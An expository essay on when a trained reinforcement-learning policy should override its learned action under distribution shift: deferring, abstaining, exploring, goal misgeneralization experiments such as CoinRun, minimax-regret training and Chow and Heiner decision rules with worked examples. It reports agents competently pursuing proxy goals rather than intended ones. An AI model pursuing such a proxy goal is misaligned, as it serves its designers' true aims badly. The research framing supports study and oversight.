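# When a trained AI policy should depart from its learned behaviour, and whether departing pays outside regular environments

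## Trained policies, departures and regular environments

A system that learns from experience learns to act in ways that suit its training situations, but its learned response may be wrong in the new situations it encounters in use. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Plaut gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee. During training, the worktop held only mugs and ingredients, but in use it also holds a vase. The robot's experience is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

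Adding vases to the training data would solve the problem for vases but not for other objects missing from the data, some of which will not have existed during training. A better learning method would not help either, because the data does not contain the answer. A robot that had also learned from a large body of text would have a better starting point, because most of what people write about vases implies that they would rather keep them. But it still could not tell whether this owner had put this vase out for the rubbish. Plaut concludes that any agent in a sufficiently general environment will face distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it meets in use. Situations unlike those in training are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

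### Policies and how they learn

In reinforcement learning, the usual formal setting for such problems, an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state *s*: here, the positions of the arm, the mugs and the vase. The agent receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, which may show only part of the state, and selects an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* and produces a reward *r*, a number that scores the step. A policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

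G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much as an equal reward ten steps earlier.

In imitation learning, a person or another system demonstrates the task, and training pushes the policy towards the demonstrator's actions without using a reward. Under either method, the policy reflects the situations that came up in training. It still produces an action for every input, including the kitchen with the vase, and the output may not show that the action is a guess. The trained action is what the policy would do in the present situation if nothing overrode it.

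### What can change, and what the agent cannot know

"Distribution shift" covers several different changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint distribution of a single step, *p*(*s*, *o*, *a*, *s′*, *r*), into five components, any of which can change: the initial states, how states produce observations, how the policy's choices become actions, the dynamics that lead from one state to the next, and the reward. For the coffee robot, a vase or a dimmer lamp is a shift in inputs. A wet mug that slips from the gripper is a shift in dynamics, because the same movement now has a different result. If the household has switched to decaffeinated coffee, the intended goal has shifted, possibly with no visible sign.

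The vase example shows that these changes interact. Only the inputs differ from training, yet the robot lacks knowledge of the goal, because the training reward never penalized breaking a vase. A policy may even competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

Evidence about one kind of shift may not apply to another. When Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds and changed one component at a time, the ranking of the algorithms varied with the component, and none was best under every change. A claim that a method "handles distribution shift" should therefore specify which kind. A shift may happen once, between training and use, or it may continue while the agent works, in which case what the agent learns during use can also go out of date.

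Uncertainty also comes in more than one form. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the standard distinction with a coin that may be biased. You could find out whether it is biased by flipping it a thousand times, but you still wouldn't know how the next flip will land. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, meaning that more information could remove it, and the rest is chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the epistemic part the reducible part.

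Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with the same structure as the vase example. A hidden fair coin flip fixes the correct label in one region of the input space, but all the training data come from a different region, where the labels have nothing to do with that flip. The uncertainty about a query in the unvisited region stays at one full bit whether there are ten training examples or ten million, yet a single observation from that region removes it. Similarly, the robot would learn nothing about the vase from another million cups of coffee on a clear worktop, but one question to the owner might resolve its uncertainty.

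Young also shows that a little overlap between the two regions does not help much. If a share η of the training examples comes from the region that matters, a set of *n* examples is almost useless until *n* reaches the order of 1/η. If one training kitchen in ten thousand has a vase, a thousand kitchens would teach the robot almost nothing about vases. The robot needs a different source of information, and some ways of setting the trained action aside provide one.

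### Five ways to depart

A departure is any replacement of the trained action. There are five kinds, and the coffee robot could try each of them.

The policy could defer, which means asking a person or another system, called the mentor, to make the decision. For example, the owner might answer "mind the vase". Asking causes an interruption and perhaps a long wait.

The robot could abstain, which means declining the trained action without handing the decision to anyone else. It then needs a fallback, a fixed action or policy that its designers believe to be safe. The obvious fallback here is to hold the arm still, although stopping would be a poor fallback for a car on a motorway. An agent that abstains also learns nothing about the action it declined. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models this by giving the agent a reward of zero when it abstains and not revealing what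 the trained policy would have earned.

It could choose another action, for instance by planning a path for the arm around the vase. This requires a model of what the arm will do, and some reason to think the model is more reliable here than the policy.

It could explore, which means acting partly in order to find something out. A light nudge would show whether the vase slides or topples.

Finally, it could adapt by changing the policy itself based on what happens in this kitchen, so that tomorrow's trained action differs from today's. Adaptation usually relies on one of the other departures for the new information it needs.

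None of these removes chance. If the vase stands on a wobbly shelf and may fall whatever anyone does, the owner cannot predict the fall any better than the robot can. Plaut would still have the agent refer such risky decisions to a supervisor, who may well take the gamble. The case for asking then depends on who should run the risk rather than who knows more.

### The rule for departing is learned too

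Something has to trigger the departure. One objection is that if the trigger also comes from training, the agent is still following what it learned.

The objection correctly describes such an agent, which has two learned rules: a policy that selects actions and a departure rule that decides when to override the policy. The departure rule may fail in the same situations as the policy. How much this matters depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose that in unfamiliar situations the policy selects the wrong action 20% of the time, and that the departure rule overlooks 20% of these situations. If the two failures are independent, the agent takes the policy's wrong action in 4% of these situations. If the rule overlooks exactly the situations in which the policy errs, it prevents none of the errors and the rate remains 20%.

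There is some reason to hope for the better case, because the departure rule only has to detect whether this worktop resembles those in training. The training data are enough for that, at least in principle, even though they can't determine what to do about a vase. This is less certain in practice, because many departure rules take their inputs from the policy's own network. If that network has learned to discard everything except mugs and ingredients, the rule gets no information about the vase.

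The results so far justify some caution. In a video-game test that Plaut describes, several established detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, though the test covered only one game with a rather subtle shift. Young's more general result is that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty does not change.

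Plaut points out that adding another AI system as supervisor repeats the problem, since the supervisor may misgeneralize too. A fixed rule, such as "stop after ten minutes without coffee", avoids learning, but somebody still had to pick the ten minutes, presumably from experience of ordinary kitchens. Departures may still be useful despite this objection, but a departure rule needs its own test in unfamiliar situations, because a good record in familiar ones is weak evidence that it will work there.

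### Three meanings of "regular"

Whether a departure helps depends on the environment as well as the agent. One possible condition is that the environment must be regular, but "regular" has at least three relevant senses.

In one sense, an environment is regular if it has stable cues, meaning that what the agent observes predicts outcomes in a lasting, learnable way. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call such environments "high-validity" and hold that skilled intuition cannot develop without them. Firefighting qualifies because a burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse. Forecasting the price of an individual stock does not, because if public information predicted the future price, the current price would already reflect it.

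An environment can have stable cues that an agent has had no chance to learn. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which they apply the lesson. In its example, a personnel manager selects candidates by a test and sees the job performance only of those who scored above 10. The link between score and performance may be stable, but the manager never sees how the other candidates would have performed. The paper calls a learning environment "wicked" when the two settings differ systematically, and "kind" when they match or differ only by random noise. The robot's kitchen is wicked in this sense but still regular, because vases break when arms hit them there, as in any other kitchen.

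Smoothness is a different property: similar situations have similar outcomes, so that knowledge carries over from one to the next. Liaw and Plaut state it as a Lipschitz condition on the reward *r* from following the trained policy in situation *x*:

|*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

The reward can change by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two situations. If *L* is 2 and a familiar situation yields a reward of 10, a situation three units away must yield at least 4, and the agent can rely on that without having been there. Plaut gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are otherwise alike. If the risk jumped for every spot above 3 mm, the condition would fail with distance measured in millimetres. Plaut replies that a better encoding of the situation would place the two spots far apart and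 so restore the condition. This is true, but someone who could construct that encoding would already know where the jump was. Plaut adds that the agent does not need the encoding itself, only a way to tell that a situation is unlike its earlier ones. Plaut says it is an open question whether existing detectors do this.

Finally, recoverability means that the agent can recover from the consequences of a mistake. Plaut calls errors "irreparable" rather than "irreversible" because some damage can't be undone but can still be made good. A broken mug can be replaced cheaply, for example, but a broken heirloom vase can't be replaced. The simplest case without recoverability is Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates beforehand which is which, so an agent that can learn only by trying finds out after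 its choice has become permanent.

An environment can have some of these properties without the others. Poker has stable cues, as Kahneman and Klein note, but also a great deal of chance, so good play reliably improves the odds without guaranteeing any single hand. A player can recover from a loss at small stakes, but may not be able to after betting their home. Someone who buys a few shares for fun has no useful cues but can easily afford the loss. At a cliff edge, by contrast, anyone can predict what one more step will do, but nobody can take the step back. Smoothness also fails at the edge. If a single centimetre separates a reward of 0 from one of −1,000, then *L* must be at least 1,000 per centimetre, and the guarantee becomes worthless a short distance from any familiar point. Plaut concedes that conditions of this type work poorly wherever two situations are alike except that recovery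 is impossible in one of them.

### The claim

The claim to test is that departing from the trained action is worthwhile only in regular environments. A departure is worthwhile if its outcome, including any drawbacks of departing, is better on average than the outcome of the trained action.

Departing from a trained policy may pay even in a very irregular environment, because the trained action there may be so poor that almost any safe fallback beats it. A reasonable argument for the opposite view is that an agent can improve on the trained action only if it knows something the policy does not reflect, which is impossible where nothing predicts anything. But this argument assumes that a departing agent must identify a better action, and an agent that stops needs only a safe fallback.

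The word "only" makes the claim strong, and its truth may depend on the sense of "regular" and the kind of departure. For instance, Plaut's theorem on asking for help allows irreparable mistakes but assumes a form of smoothness. Exploration does badly in Heaven or Hell because the agent cannot undo the one try that would be informative. A mentor who already knows where each action leads could tell the agent which to choose in a single answer.

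## What a trained policy does when nothing overrides it

Whether departing from learned behaviour helps depends on what the trained action would have achieved. In an unfamiliar situation, a policy may generalize correctly, lose its competence, or stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both kinds of failure in one simulated world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and kept following as it lost more and more reward, even though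 its observations included the reward it had received so far.

Incompetence would have been a less harmful failure here. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas the follower scored well below zero, so it would have done better to depart from its learned behaviour even by just standing still. But incompetence can also do serious harm. Plaut cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

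A trained policy can generalize correctly to some new inputs, where departing from it would improve nothing, and still fail on similar ones. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6. The model was supposed to ask the user for each unknown value and then answer. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns, though none of the examples had either number, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

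### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example of a competent policy with a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many as they like.

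Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. During training, the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. According to Plaut, such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

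The agent still picks up many coins this way, because they often lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the tests. A crude script that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done 3.63 percentage points better only because it was better at staying alive. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy from Aligned AI, where two of its authors work, but this comparison does not depend on the remedy.

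To test whether the agent had learned to "go to the wall" or "go right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same reward signal had thus produced two different wrong goals in two parts of one system. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later studied when such an agent should ask for help, and found signs that its internal state does not represent the coin at all.

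### Why the training data leave the goal open

Let *R* be a reward for getting the coin and *R′* a reward for reaching the right end of the level. The two are equal in every training level, so a policy that pursues either one gets the same score. As with the vase, more data of the same kind would not help.

The outcome then depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning which solutions it tends to reach when several fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy goal that is simpler than the intended one or earns reward more often. For example, "go right" is presumably simpler than "find the small yellow object and go there".

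Inductive bias is hard to predict in detail. In one maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents with PPO on images of mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Neither preference is a mistake in itself, because whether the agent should choose the gem depends on whether its designer wanted it to reach lines or yellow things.

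One answer from a person may be enough to resolve the ambiguity. The Aligned AI method compared the training levels with unlabelled images from the new ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each. Armstrong and colleagues report that after this choice and some further training in the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of tests.

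A policy can also learn the wrong goal when its training data distinguish that goal from the right one. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful throughout. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. The training data distinguished the two goals, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in 25 steps that training did little to correct it.

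### Errors that feed on themselves

The shield collectors caused their own distribution shift by destroying the monsters. This can happen to any policy that takes a series of actions, because each action affects what the policy observes next. In imitation learning, a very small error rate can grow into a large one this way.

Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations that its demonstrator visited. One error takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went and, in the worst case, it then errs at every later step. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and adding this up over *T* steps gives the expected number of errors:

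Σ_{t=1}^{T} [1 − (1 − ε)^t] ≈ εT²/2, when εT is small

With ε at 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the imitator makes about 4.9 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if errors had no further effect. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average to 18.8. But if the imitator always returns to familiar situations within five wrong steps, it averages at most 0.5 errors on the 100-step task.

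A policy that has gone off course can recover only if the environment allows it and the policy has learned how. Expert demonstrations often teach little about recovery, because a good driver, for example, rarely has to steer back from the edge of the road. One remedy is to let the policy act during training and have the demonstrator supply the correct action for each situation the policy reaches.

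Agents that learn from reward can do the same kind of damage. Shah and colleagues trained an agent continuously in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees. The more trees were standing, the faster new ones grew. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always an improvement. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers let regrowth fall to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and further experience could no longer correct its policy.

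### Drift towards an average answer

Many researchers expected neural networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, with wrong and overconfident answers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern in image and text models. Across eight datasets, the less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the outputs came to a single constant. This constant was often close to the best answer that a network could give without seeing the input at all:

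f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

Here *L* is the loss that training minimizes and the *y_i* are the correct answers in the training data. *f** is the average of those answers for a network that predicts a number under squared error, and the frequency of each class for an ordinary classifier.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. An unfamiliar input tends to match the weights poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, the accumulated biases came close to *f**.

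Whether the constant output is cautious depends on what the network learned to predict. The researchers set a task with ten classes of photographs, in which a correct label earned 1, a wrong label −4 and abstaining 0. They trained one network to predict the reward for each option. Averaged over the training data, choosing any class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the averages will abstain. This network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the photographs. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

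Caution here was part of the trained action, so a separate departure rule would have added less. There is no assurance that a policy that imitates a driver will be cautious. If the driver held the wheel straight 95% of the time, a policy that drifted towards the average action would hold it straight too, which is fine on an open road but not at a bend.

The pattern also has exceptions. Images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier pushed its outputs away from the constant. When the researchers blurred photographs, the predictions of an age-estimation network drifted toward the constant as expected, but when they added speckled noise, it predicted higher ages, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. Kang and colleagues did not test policies that act over many steps. The pattern would probably not have helped in CoinRun, where moving a coin a few pixels wide leaves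 most of the picture familiar.

### Training for more situations in advance

Designers can try to train a policy that needs less overriding. The standard technique is domain randomization, which trains the policy to maximize its average return across many varied, randomly generated environments.

A little variety in training can be enough if it is the right kind. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. In the shield-collecting experiment, training on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 stopped agents from collecting shields they didn't need, because the longer episodes included periods without monsters. The original CoinRun agents had trained on a huge variety of layouts and obstacles, but they also needed variety in the coin's position.

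An average gives little weight to rare environments, and there are two well-known alternatives. Worst-case optimization chooses the policy whose lowest return in any environment is as high as possible. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The regret of a policy π in an environment θ is the gap between its expected return *V* and the best return that any policy could expect there:

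G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An invented example shows how the three objectives differ. A mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the corner of the maze. One policy always runs to the corner, and another seeks the cheese.

| Maze | Share of training | Best possible return | Corner-runner | Cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 98.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
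| Cheese elsewhere | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cheese-seeker's average return is 0.990 and the other policy's is 0.989, so training barely favours the cheese-seeker. Optimizing for the worst case doesn't favour it at all, because both policies get 0 when the cheese is out of reach. Minimizing the largest regret does favour it, because its largest regret is 0 and the other policy's is 1.

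Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into two theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can fall short of the best true return by more than some amount *C*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use. Real training finds only approximately optimal policies, say those whose average true return in training is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets that standard and still pursues the proxy perfectly in use, where its average true return falls short of the best by more than β*C*.

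Minimax regret rules this out. In the paper's model, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the training process can select, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them. For the coffee robot, somebody would have to generate kitchens with vases and set the penalty for breaking one in advance.

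To test the idea, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In one game, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Domain randomization produced the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish game.

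The regret-based methods use an adversary, a program that stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains the agent on them. In the corner game, the agent learned the right goal under all of these methods at a 1% share, and under some at lower shares. The most advanced method used ACCEL, an adversary that also edits stored levels to make new ones, and calculated the best possible return exactly. It remained robust in all three games at every share above zero.

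Outside a toy game, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return exactly. When ACCEL used the highest return the agent had achieved in a level as an estimate, it did worse than domain randomization in the chest game. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary's estimates of regret were too low there. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the adversary also had none to amplify unless its edits could create them.

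Training on the right situations may not erase what an agent learned before. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, 12 of them on one goal and 96 on two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. If each object has a score, the probability of choosing A over B can be modelled as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_A − score_B))

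so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Scores that the researchers fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Its behaviour in unfamiliar mazes was therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required that.

After the second stage of training, the agents still placed some value on features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals had a feature in common, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. A model with 57 parameters, fitted to 298 agents, predicted the agents' preferences from their training history. Some of these agents had trained with irrelevant objects present. A version of the model that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order had a fairly small effect.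 All the agents used one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and each pipeline was run only once.

### How far broad training can replace departures

A defender of broad training can accept Plaut's point that no training covers every situation and still argue that partial coverage is useful, because the agent does not need to ask, stop or explore wherever its trained behaviour is correct.

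The reply has good support where designers know what to vary. Relocating a small share of the coins made a large difference, and varying the training data has also helped at least some systems outside games. Plaut cites Kärkkäinen and Joo, who found that face classifiers with the same architecture did better overall, and more evenly across racial groups, when trained on a racially balanced dataset. Minimax regret goes further, because designers need not know which levels are distinguishing as long as the training process can produce and score them. But that condition is demanding, and if nobody thought of vases, the training process cannot produce levels with the robot's vase in them. Making models larger does not remove the problem either. Plaut notes that language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift in a wide range of settings.

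Broad training can make the remaining failures worse. Langosco and colleagues point out that a merely incompetent agent causes accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. For example, training with varied obstacles made the CoinRun agent better at running past the coin.

I think the defender is right about how often departures are needed and Plaut is right that the need never disappears. If broader training cuts the share of unfamiliar situations from one in ten to one in a thousand, a departure rule is needed only a hundredth as often, but its designers also have a hundredth as many natural cases to test it on.

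## How to calculate whether a departure pays

A departure rule can do harm through false alarms even when the agent seldom needs to depart, so whether to have one depends on whether it prevents more harm than it causes. The simplest case is a single decision, in which the agent either takes the trained action or accepts a known loss to avoid it.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for machines that recognize patterns. Such a machine either names the class of an input or rejects the input, for example by leaving a smudged digit for a clerk to read. Chow's rule is to depart when the expected loss of the trained action exceeds the cost of departing. If a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and rejection costs *c*, the machine should reject an input *x* when

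max_z P(z | x) < 1 − c

Here P(*z* | *x*) is the probability that *z* is the right answer for *x*. At a rejection cost of 0.2, the machine should answer only if its best answer has at least an 80% chance of being right.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets *c* depend on the input, so waking the owner at night can have a higher *c* than asking at breakfast. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for losses in general, so a broken vase can count as a larger loss than spilt milk.

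A rough estimate of the probability is often good enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a machine with a rejection cost of 0.2 makes the same decision whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold leads to the wrong decision. If a network reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, the machine will answer at an expected loss of 0.3 when it could have rejected at a loss of 0.2. Such a network is poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

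Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the machine rejects inputs at different thresholds. If the rejection cost *c* rises slightly, the machine starts to answer some inputs that it used to reject, and each of these has an error probability of about *c*. Adding up these errors as *c* rises from zero gives the total error rate without checking any answers. But this only works if the probabilities are correct. In an unfamiliar environment, the calculated error rate might be too low because the network is overconfident.

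### When the alarm is unreliable

Many agents have no trustworthy probability for each situation, only an alarm that is sometimes wrong. Heiner (1983) studied a similar problem in economics. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, he argued that people follow rules of thumb, rather than choose the best action afresh each time, because they often misjudge when an action is appropriate. An extra option can therefore leave them worse off.

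Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out Heiner's criterion for whether an option is worth having. Applied to departures, it uses five quantities:

- *p* is how often departing is right.
- *r* is the chance that the agent departs when departing is right.
- *w* is the chance that it departs when departing is wrong.
- *g* is the gain from departing when it is right.
- *l* is the loss from departing when it is wrong.

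On average, the option brings a gain of *prg* and a loss of (1 − *p*)*wl* per situation. It is worth having if the gain is larger, which gives Heiner's reliability condition:

r/w > (l/g) · (1 − p)/p

The left side measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of situation apart. Heiner called the right side the tolerance limit. It rises steeply as *p* falls, because an agent that rarely needs to depart has many more chances to depart wrongly than rightly.

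### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of the situations an agent meets are unfamiliar. The trained action fails in 60% of those and 5% of the rest, and each failure lowers the agent's score by 1. The agent can ask a mentor who is always right, which lowers its score by 0.1. Its detector raises an alarm in 80% of unfamiliar situations and 5% of familiar ones.

In 10,000 situations, 200 are unfamiliar and 9,800 familiar, so the detector raises 160 correct alarms and 490 false ones. If the agent carried on after all 650 alarms, it would fail 96 times in the unfamiliar situations and about 24.5 times in the familiar ones. The expected loss per alarm is 120.5/650, or about 0.185. Asking has a smaller loss of 0.1, so by Chow's rule the agent should ask.

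Heiner's condition leads to the same decision. In an unfamiliar situation, asking avoids an expected loss of 0.6 but incurs a loss of 0.1, so the net gain *g* is 0.5. In a familiar one, asking avoids an expected loss of only 0.05 and incurs the same loss of 0.1, so the net loss *l* is 0.05. The required ratio is (0.05/0.5) × (0.98/0.02) = 4.9, and the detector's ratio is higher, at 0.8/0.05 = 16. The two rules must agree here because Heiner's condition is Chow's comparison applied to all the alarms together.

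A worse detector or a more expensive mentor can change the result:

| False alarms | Cost of asking | Expected loss of carrying on after an alarm | *r*/*w* | Required *r*/*w* | Net saving per 10,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.185 | 16 | 4.9 | 55.5 |
| 15% | 0.1 | 0.104 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.185 | 16 | 18.4 | −9.5 |

With a false alarm rate of 15%, asking the mentor is barely worthwhile. With a rate of 5% and a cost of 0.2, the agent would do better to ignore the alarm, even though the detector is as accurate as in the first case and the mentor is still always right. A mentor who was wrong 10% of the time would have about the same effect as this higher cost, because each wrong answer would lead to a failure.

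Asking every time would not be sensible either, because over 10,000 situations it would be as bad as 1,000 failures, while the trained action causes 610. A perfect detector would avoid the equivalent of 100 failures, and the detector in the first row achieves a little over half of that.

If broader training reduced the share of unfamiliar situations in the example from 2% to 0.1% and nothing else changed, the required ratio would rise from 4.9 to 99.9. A detector that still caught 80% of unfamiliar situations would then have to keep false alarms to at most about 0.8% of familiar ones.

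An agent may also respond badly to a good alarm. Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, presents a later result of Heiner's for this case. If ρ is the agent's chance of departing after an alarm divided by its chance of departing without one, the combined reliability ratio is

[r(ρ − 1) + 1] / [w(ρ − 1) + 1]

where *r* and *w* describe the detector alone. Suppose the agent in the first row asks after 90% of alarms and also asks in 5% of situations without one. Then ρ is 18 and the combined ratio falls from 16 to about 7.9. Asking still pays, but this agent could not simply adopt a richer signal and expect to do better. Under certain assumptions, Heiner showed that the combined reliability first rises with the amount of information in the signal and then falls, as the signal becomes too hard to interpret. The peak comes after the first errors of interpretation have appeared, so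 some misreading is worth accepting for a better signal.

### What a volatile environment does to the condition

Heiner argued that people become less reliable as their environment becomes more volatile, so fewer actions meet the condition and behaviour becomes more rigid. This seems to support the claim that departures are worthwhile only in regular environments. If cues stop predicting anything, the detector raises alarms equally often in both kinds of situation, so *r*/*w* falls to 1.

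But volatility can also lower the required ratio. Suppose that 20% of situations in the worked example are unfamiliar instead of 2%. The required ratio falls to 0.1 × (0.8/0.2) = 0.4, which even an alarm that goes off at random meets. The trained action now has an average loss of 0.16, compared with 0.1 for asking, so an agent with no better detector would do best to ask every time. Heiner's argument therefore depends on the agent's reliability falling faster than the required ratio. It also assumes that the gain from a correct departure does not grow as the trained action gets worse.

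Langlois gives an example in which departing is worthwhile because the environment is hard to predict. The environment has three possible states, and the agent earns 3 if it matches the state with the right action and 0 if it doesn't. A fourth, "generic" action always earns 2. An agent that matches correctly more than two thirds of the time should keep trying to match. Below that, it should switch to the generic action, which requires no cues. Langlois notes that the agent's performance never improves as volatility rises. Departing can still be worthwhile, because an agent that guesses at random earns 1 on average and the generic action earns 2, though this is less than the agent could earn in a predictable world.

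This reply works only if some action really does earn the same in every state. A volatile environment may not contain one.

### From one decision to a sequence

A single departure can change every later situation the agent meets. To account for this, let *V*_π(*s*) be the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows the trained policy π, and let *Q*_π(*s*, *a*) be its expected return if it first takes action *a* and then follows π. The difference is the advantage of *a*:

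A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

An action's advantage measures how much one departure gains if the AI returns to the trained policy immediately afterwards. The trained policy's actions have an average advantage of zero.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used advantages to compare whole policies. Let *J* be a policy's expected return from the start and let π̃ be the policy with departures included. Their performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard in 1960 as well, is

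J(π̃) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_{s∼d_π̃, a∼π̃} [A_π(s, a)]

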